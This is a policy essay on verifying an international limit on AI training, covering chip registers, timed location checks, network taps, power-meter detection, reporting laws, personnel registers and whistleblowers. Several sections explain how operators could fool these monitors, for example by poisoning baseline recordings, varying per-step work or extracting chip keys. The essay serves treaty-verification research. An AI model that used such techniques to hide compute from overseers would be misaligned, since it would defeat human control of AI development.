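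New chips can disappear on the way to the customer, since they often pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. They rate this method as weak, because people can forge documents. They rate site inspections as strong, but want inspectors to check that the machines run, not just read the labels. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas that had serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at short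 notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The owner could cheat by extracting the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign replies, and having a machine in the permitted country answer instead. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The method also misses chips that are still in a warehouse.

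Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to check a chip's location. One of the analysts, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed replies met all their criteria, which included accuracy and security. The analysts also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

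The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chips to have a way to show their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if tracking is feasible, China would have little reason to accept a treaty under which its chips report to servers that only the United States controls, so the two countries would probably have to run the servers together.

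### Checking what the chips compute

An operator can still use a registered chip in the right building for forbidden work. To rule this out, verifiers could account for each cluster's chip-hours. The operator would list every large job and the chip-hours it took, and the verifiers would check that the jobs are real and that they add up to the cluster's full capacity. If very few chip-hours are left unexplained, they are not enough for a large secret training run.

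Verifiers could check that a job is real by repeating a small random sample of it on chips they trust and comparing the results. If an operator misreports a share *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

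The operator might fake a training history that reproduces correctly, though, and researchers are still working on tests for this. Repeating the work also exposes valuable code and data, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments consider secure. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a smaller version for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune or run a model. The provider saves intermediate results, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside a protected part of a processor. This would expose a provider that secretly used a different model, but it would not reveal what else its chips were doing.

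Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap, a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes a hash of everything that passes through, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The operator keeps the data, and verifiers can later pick a fingerprint and demand that the operator present the matching data at a secure facility. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites parts of their headers, because an operator might hide information in either. It would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not prevent the training run itself. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

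Taps between the chips would show the training itself, but according to Baker and colleagues, a complete set would require changes to the proprietary hardware that connects the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer the simpler approach of limiting the network's speed. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text out, but not the constant exchange of updates in a large training run.

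### What power meters can reveal

The most progress in 2026 came from power sensors. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training and did worse on disguises that were not among those examples. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted jobs, some only about five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

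But the detector depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level. The detector then missed all the training in one test where training ran alongside permitted work. It still raised no false alarms, so an inspector would not have noticed the problem. Verifiers would therefore need to be certain what a chip was doing while they recorded it.

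Putting one power meter on a whole building would be cheaper. In a large training run, all the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide. Operators could hide a run by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the program caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute a model needed to learn equally well by 93% to 267%. Nobody has yet tested the program on a real data centre.

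Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The problem is that the energy cost of an operation varies, for example with the number format. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, report it as expensive, and spend the saved energy on secret work. The meter's energy budget then allows hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, of up to

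*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + slack.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. The slack comes from cooling, idling and other overheads. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 1 unit. Even without slack, the operator could hide work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity, if it fits in the remaining time.

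Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case in which hidden work equals 116% of declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. If verifiers can also re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%, which is still a lot at scale. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it amounts to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days.

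### Records made by the chips

The most complete information about a chip's work is on the chip itself. Baker and colleagues describe how a chip could accept only approved system software and sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Chips can also support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on their secret data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety evaluations.

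These features are also the hardest to trust. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections on other chips, and a government would have far more money and unlimited physical access. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily rely on records from chips that the other side's companies designed. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

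*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governments, such as compute meters on chips and cryptographic proofs of training. Scher and Thiergart also expected most of their methods to need years of research. They argue that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but a treaty signed soon would then have to be more intrusive than one signed later.

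### What companies already have to report

Some governments already require companies to report large training runs or the resulting models. None of these laws was written to verify a treaty, and other governments learn little from them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the information | What a foreign government can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, for models offered in the EU | The European Commission, within two weeks | A public list of models, without trade secrets |
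| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The public for safety documents, a state office for incidents | The public documents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The US government | Nothing |

The EU's rule is the closest to a treaty declaration, because it applies to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold or when it becomes clear that it will. But the law exempts military and national-security uses and doesn't cover models that are never offered in the EU, so a secret state project would fall outside it for both reasons.

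California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They do not have to announce a training run or publish its size. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way of gathering evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the government gets some power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

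A 2024 US Commerce Department proposal, which never took effect, would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. The cluster reports would be especially useful for a treaty because inspectors can check them against sales records and buildings.

All three thresholds could also miss a very capable model. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took only a little more than half the compute set by the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of that set by California's.

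### When 1% of the chips are missing

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a register covers ten million H100-class chips with an error of 1%. That sounds accurate, but it leaves 100,000 chips missing. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which a real training run might achieve 40%. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the missing chips could perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

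three times the limit. The table turns the calculation around and gives the number of missing chips that would be enough to break various limits in 90 days.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 320,000 | 3.2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 0.32% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 0.032% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 320 | 0.0032% |

Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals for outright bans at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Verifying these bans would require registers that differ a thousandfold in accuracy. Patient violators make the task harder, because about 8,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

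The calculation assumes that one project has all the missing chips, but some will have broken or been scrapped without a record, and others will belong to unconnected small companies. A cluster of 100,000 H100s also needs about 100 megawatts of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten think such a cluster would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. The 1% error matters most when limits are low, because a few hundred chips don't need a special building or a power station.

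Much larger numbers of chips can go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The rest is a statistical estimate of undetected smuggling, and Feldgoise notes that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling is hidden. By the arithmetic above, 660,000 H100s working together could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

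However, these smugglers evaded export controls, not a register that the buyers' own government had agreed to keep. A treaty would oblige China to declare the smuggled chips, which would mean admitting that they had arrived illegally. An amnesty for the owners might persuade China to declare them. Without an amnesty, these chips would be the obvious source for a hidden cluster.

A register would also allow simple cross-checks. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with smuggling, and anyone could find it in public trade statistics. If both countries had to list serial numbers, inspectors could identify each missing server.

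### How fast do better methods erode a limit?

Even a perfect register would become less useful over time. Suppose that better methods, as they spread, cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ after log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years. If the cut were tenfold each year, the same hundredfold reduction would take two years. A violation would then need 320 chips instead of the 32,000 in the table, and would fit in a large room instead of requiring an industrial site.

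Estimates of the real rate vary a great deal.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 2.7-fold | 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.7 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Median of direct comparisons between models | 2 years |

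The 2.7-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with other estimates and gives a similar rate, 3.2-fold a year, for the fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed level on a science test. Even Ho and colleagues' figure has a wide 95% interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would put the hundredfold fall anywhere between 2.5 and 8 years away.

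*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there were so few models to compare. Its measure is also broader than that of Ho and colleagues, who studied how efficiently models learn from text in the main phase of training. Benchmark scores also reflect better data and whatever developers do to a model afterwards. A treaty is concerned with finished models, so the broader measure is more relevant, though less precise.

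Researchers also dispute whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that the gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at very small scales, all the innovations tested together produced only about an eightfold gain. Most of the measured progress at large scale came from one change, the switch to the transformer. If this pattern continues, small hidden clusters will benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest. But a treaty could also go years with little erosion and then lose most of its safety margin to one invention.

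These rates describe how quickly someone finds better methods, but others can use those methods only once they spread. At a rate of threefold a year, a country that learns each method four months late needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the leader for the same result, and one a year behind needs three times as much. Even if governments could block all lawful spread for a year, which they can't, they would delay the erosion of a compute limit by only about a year. This is the best argument for counting chips without tracking knowledge, as long as negotiators base the limit on the best known methods.

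Falling compute requirements could also make a violation too small for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, mainly from satellite images, if nobody tries to hide them. A 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, an equally capable run of the same length would need fewer than 10,000 after about 13 months, or after about six months if it fell tenfold a year.

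### Ways around a chip count

A state could also spread its hidden chips over many sites. Training works best when the chips are close together, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. Spreading chips out this way makes searching for large buildings much less useful, but it doesn't affect a register that tracks individual chips. The limits on connection speed would also apply to small declared sites. Both measures help only with chips that inspectors know about, so training over many sites is most dangerous when combined with smuggling.

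Developers also improve models after the main training run. They train reasoning models by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. This is the same kind of work as answering customers, so a speed limit designed to permit ordinary use might also permit much of this training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a fixed limit on post-training compute. Another proposal requires a licence for any change that makes a model more capable.

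A limit on training runs does not stop users from getting more out of a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or running many copies at once. They can also do this on chips that a treaty was not written for. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialised in running models, such as Groq's, has been growing since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for large training runs, but a determined state might use them for training anyway. A register that left them out would miss much of what a country could do with its models.

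Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, needs so few chips that no chip register could detect it. A single H100 could train a 32-billion-parameter student on answers from DeepSeek's R1 in a little over three weeks. But students rarely do much better than their teachers, so if a treaty held back every large training run, distillation would mostly spread abilities that already exist.

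### Lower limits and checks on large-scale use

The usual reply is to lower the limit as methods improve. That keeps the same abilities under control, but inspectors have to cover many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of the smaller sites do ordinary computing for hospitals, banks and universities, which would have good reasons to object to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the limit falls. Tracking new chips from the factory still works at low limits, because there are few factories.

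Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments learn what new models can do and prepare defences before others can build similar models. For example, a government that learned of a model's hacking skills a year early could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. If states needed more time, they could slow chip production or restrict the large experiments that produce better algorithms.

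They also propose monitoring the large-scale use of models as well as training. Anyone who trains a model in secret, distils one or downloads one still needs chips to run it, and needs thousands of chips for it to do the work of a large organisation. The same registers, taps and meters could cover that use. This monitoring works best against economic and military projects that need millions of working copies. It is weaker against a small team that runs a few copies to look for flaws in another country's power grid, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without large-scale use. Chip records and network taps might eventually reveal such small jobs on declared chips, but power meters probably would not, because the power used would fall within their margin of error.

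## Could states declare their AI researchers, hiring and investments?

A small secret team may escape detection by power meters and chip registers, but its members know what they are working on. Negotiators could therefore ask states to report on their AI staff as well as their chips. "Personnel reporting" can mean any of three duties, though, and inspectors would learn something different from each.

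| Duty | What the state does | What inspectors could learn about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Headcounts | Declares how many people work in each role at each covered laboratory | Whether the staff fits the declared work, and whether many people have left without explanation |
| Move notices | Reports when named specialists change employer or country | Where rare skills are gathering, for example at a company with no declared project |
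| Access to staff | Lets inspectors question employees in private | The violation itself, if somebody describes it or contradicts a declaration |

Suppose a laboratory declares 60 people who run large training jobs, and a year later declares only 25, although it has as many chips as before. This would not break the agreement, but inspectors could ask where the other 35 went. A laboratory that replaced all 35 would report the same total, so states would have to report leavers and joiners separately. A state could also keep people on their old payroll while they work somewhere else. Baker and colleagues come close to proposing headcounts for AI. They would compare a company's claimed number of employees with the usual number for such work, to check that it is not hiding staff from inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention's yearly forms already include staff numbers at defence laboratories.

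Notices of job moves would name individual researchers. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, since it would have the United States and China monitor where important researchers work. If twenty specialists in very large training runs joined a company that had declared no such run, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. They would learn much less from a single move. If an engineer took a compute-saving method abroad, the notice would be one line giving the old and new employers, but not the method.

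Only access to staff could expose a violation directly. Harack and colleagues list such access and controls on personnel among the components of verification, and Baker and colleagues work out in some detail how access to staff could operate.

### Records that governments already keep

The United States and China already record a good deal of the lawful movement of AI specialists and money, but they do this to block some of it rather than to reassure each other.

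An American company needs a deemed-export licence before it gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. The licence files are probably the closest thing to an official record of who may share what technical knowledge with whom. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 35% of companies cited licensing delays.

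The licence files also leave out some transfers of AI-related technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China* describes a policy that took effect on October 7, 2022, the day the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It lets American companies release technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. A company that needs a licence to ship a chip to Shanghai may not need one to explain related technology to a Chinese engineer in California. Many methods for training models are not on any control list, so they don't appear in the files either.

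Visa checks cover some of the same people. An employer that petitions for a skilled foreign worker must usually certify whether the job will require an export licence, and consular officers can send applicants in sensitive fields for a longer security review.

The main American record of investment is the outbound-investment notice. Since 2025, investors have had to tell the Treasury about certain investments in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies. Congress has since written the programme into law and extended it to more countries and more kinds of deal, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews inbound investment for national security risks. Proskauer's *Treasury's latest moves* describes a planned fast track for some foreign investors.

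China's controls on people are stricter. New exit rules, State Council Order 841, took effect on September 15, 2026. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other authorities may stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

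Lawyers read the rule differently. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, Song and Guan (2026) stress that it requires a violation, that nobody can lose the right to leave just because of their job or employer, and that it creates no new exit approval system. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that works on trade controls, reads the rule in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific law such as an export control. The wording supports Song and Guan's view that a violation is needed, although "other regulations" could cover a great deal.

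Chinese practice seems to go further than Song and Guan's reading. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that since the start of the year China had been restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials have now told some executives of AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also need permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays the report. Earlier controls applied to university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies (정, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, 2026). All of this rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. If they are right, Beijing already has something like a register of its most important AI specialists. Bloomberg also expects the policy may push ambitious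 people to leave early in their careers, in which case they would be gone before officials registered them.

China also tightened its rules on investment abroad. Order 837, in force since July 1, 2026, is the State Council's first regulation on the subject, according to *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (兰, 王 and 解, 2026). Earlier rules came mainly from ministries (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The order controls what investors move across the border and creates a security review for overseas investments. It extends to individuals as well as companies, which matters for AI because founders often hold shares in a foreign parent company in their own names.

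### The Manus case

The AI start-up Manus has dealt with several of these controls. It began in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025 with an agent that could do market research or write software on its own. Soon afterwards Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that, after other investors publicly criticised the deal, the US Treasury asked Benchmark whether the new rules on outbound investment covered it. Benchmark's lawyers thought the rules did not apply. Manus built its product on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and only fine-tuned some of them. Its parent was also a Cayman Islands company, with staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

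In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought the company in December for about $2 billion and promised "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" (Fortune, 2025). In January, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment.

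In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two Manus founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) reports that they could still travel within the country. Order 841 did not exist yet, so Beijing evidently did not need it to keep them from leaving.

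On April 27, the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law". According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had used its 2021 foreign investment rules to undo a completed deal. Chinese export controls and data rules could not have reversed a change of ownership. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which made the move to Singapore largely irrelevant.

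Separating the two companies took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June, Meta had blocked Manus from its data systems and told its own staff to phase out the product, while Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a $2 billion plan by early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, under which Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had produced since Meta bought the company on December 29. On September 1, Manus announced that it was independent again under its founding team. The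 announcement doesn't mention who owns the company or where it is now incorporated.

Beijing could reverse the sale, and Manus could delete data, but neither could remove what Meta's engineers had learned in about five months of working with Manus. Some of Ji's knowledge had spread before Meta was involved, and an exit ban in 2026 could not take it back. In 2024, Ji published a series of open models that tried to reproduce OpenAI's o1, and shared lessons that Ji valued at "dozens of H100 GPUs".

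The case also suggests that declaring investments would be harder than it sounds. American lawyers concluded that Manus was not Chinese while some of its staff still worked in China, and Beijing treated it as Chinese after it had left. If a treaty had no common rule for deciding a company's nationality, both states might leave such a company out of their declarations, and each could defend its decision. There is also little sign that official records uncovered either deal. The Treasury asked its questions after a public row, and China announced its review after Meta had announced the purchase, though officials in both countries may have known more than they said.

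### Would governments share these records?

A specialist's move can leave a record in both countries, such as a Chinese travel approval and an American work visa. An inspectorate that received both could compare them, as the IAEA does with exports of nuclear equipment. If Beijing let a researcher out for a conference and the researcher then joined a laboratory in California, the two records would not match. The two states already hold much of the necessary data. Song and Guan expect Chinese authorities to check passport use, travel histories and household registration against each other more often under the new rules.

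But each government collects these records partly to keep capability from the other, and handing them over would help its rival. Beijing could use a list of refused export licences to see which technologies Washington considers most valuable, and a list of approved ones to see which routes are still open. American companies could use Beijing's travel list to identify people to recruit. Investment files could expose shell companies that a state uses for spying or smuggling, and the state would be unlikely to disclose those voluntarily.

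Sharing company details even within one government causes worry. A law that President Trump signed in August 2025 requires yearly reports to two congressional committees on certain licence applications, including those for blacklisted recipients in China. The reports include the applicant, the recipient, the item, its value and whether the government approved the sale. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters should weigh impact of new BIS licensing transparency law* (2025), a lawyer warned that a company could sue over a leak only after its reputation had suffered. Companies would object far more to sending the same details to an inspectorate with Chinese staff.

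Whether the records are worth this trouble depends on the agreement. Under a limit on training runs, they would be only weak evidence that the limit is out of date, and yearly totals would be nearly as useful while revealing fewer secrets. Under a ban on transferring know-how, individual records could be evidence of a violation, but a state that secretly arranged a forbidden transfer would be unlikely to record it honestly. Shared records would mostly catch private individuals and companies that broke the ban without their government's help, which both governments might want.

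### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors may learn more by talking to employees. Baker and colleagues want the inspected state to send relevant staff regularly to a building that the inspectors have secured near the staff's offices. Encrypted messages would not be safe enough, because the state might film its employees or tamper with their computers. If everyone has to go and stay for the same length of time, the state cannot tell from the visits who reported something.

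An employee may know that a declaration is false without knowing about any violation. An engineer might see, for example, that the company has declared a training job at twice its true size. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees read what their employer has declared about their own work. They suggest putting the declarations on a computer in a room where one representative of each side keeps watch without seeing the screen. The inspectors would not read the declarations either, but would take a hash to check that the employee saw the same version that the state had submitted elsewhere.

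Interviews may reveal a violation even when no one intends to blow the whistle, for instance when two colleagues describe the same month's work differently. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The inspected state also needs protection. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance, and an employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to look for evidence but could not hand over models, data or code. The state could ask its employees afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets, but those conversations would also give the employer a chance to pressure staff about their answers.

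Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports with training, financial rewards and asylum. Inspectors would pay a reward only if independent evidence confirmed the report, so nobody could profit from inventing one.

Asylum does little for a whistleblower who cannot leave the country. If Beijing has to approve foreign travel by an executive's spouse and children, an executive who blows the whistle may have to choose between safety and family. The UN Security Council tried to address the same problem in Iraq in 2002, when Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to take interviewees and their relatives out of the country. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and China would have to suspend its exit controls for the witnesses it covers.

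Deciding whom to interview is also difficult. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, far too many to interview regularly. A state could leave out the people who know about a violation, or send impostors. Baker and colleagues would search publication records and social media for people the state left out, and test whether interviewees have the knowledge their jobs require. Impostors could also report the deception. But Baker and colleagues admit that all these safeguards may fail against a state that divides a project into small parts and gives them only to loyal people.

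National intelligence agencies can look for sources without the other state's help, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, because an international inspectorate allowed to spy would be a new risk to all its members. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

### How likely is it that somebody talks?

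Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, and each decides independently. With *n* insiders, the chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The table gives this chance for groups of different sizes, including the contributors that Baker and colleagues counted in the papers on two well-known models.

| Insiders | Chance of a report within a year | Within three months |
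|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 5% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 57% | 19% |
| 200 | 87% | 39% |
| 529 (all contributors to Llama 3) | More than 99% | 74% |

A government would probably fail to keep a project with 200 insiders secret for years. But a forbidden training run may last only three months, and the chance that those insiders would expose it before it ended is less than half.

The 1% reporting rate is only an assumption. At that rate, the 27,000 employees of Iraq's nuclear programme would have made about 270 reports a year. Even if each employee had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting in a given year, the probability of at least one report that year would have been 93%, yet the core of the programme stayed hidden. Many of those employees did not know what they were working on, had no safe way to tell anyone, and faced terrible punishment if they did. Regular private meetings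 with inspectors might raise the rate a great deal, but nobody has tried them in a secret AI project.

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. The same security service may watch all the insiders, and the same patriotism or fear for their families may keep them all quiet. Suppose that in half of all cases the state controls insiders so well that none will ever talk, and in the other half each insider has a 2% chance of talking within a year. The average is still 1%, but the chance that 200 insiders produce a report within a year falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50%. For 20 insiders, the chance hardly changes, from 18% to 17%, so assuming independence overstates the chance of a report mainly when there are many insiders.

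States also choose their insiders, and it is easier to find 20 completely reliable people than 200, so a small group probably also has a lower reporting rate per person. If careful vetting reduced that rate to 0.2% a year, the chance that any of the 20 would report within a year would be only about 4%.

### When fewer people need to know

AI models already do much of the software work in AI development, and Baker and colleagues expect that automation may reduce how many people a project needs. If a project that once took 200 insiders takes 20, the result of the simple calculation drops from 87% to 18%. Headcounts and move notices would also become less useful, because a government could run a secret project without moving many specialists.

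Even with automation, a hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and people who pay the bills, all of whom Baker and colleagues count as possible whistleblowers. A forbidden training run inside a declared data centre needs far fewer people. Automation could leave only a handful of officials, researchers and system managers who know what the chips are doing, so inspectors would rely more heavily on checks of the chips themselves.

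Cheating those checks may require rare skills. Two academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security and Europe at least 200. Only a handful of American groups are very good at breaking hardware protections, and they know each other. Inspectors could probably identify most people with these skills and offer each a private meeting. That would be cheap and useful, at least until AI models learn to do this work too.

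Another suggestion is to train the AI models that replace human engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then be insiders who could talk. The copies of such a model shouldn't be counted as independent witnesses, because once somebody has changed the model's weights, none of its copies will report anything.

### Objections to a register of people

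A register of named specialists would let officials, perhaps including foreign ones, see where people work and when they travel. For most agreements, negotiators can avoid this by asking only for headcounts. They would also have to merge small groups, because a report that a laboratory has one head of large-scale training identifies that person as clearly as a name would. But inspectors could then no longer pick out the rarest specialists, whose moves they would most like to know about.

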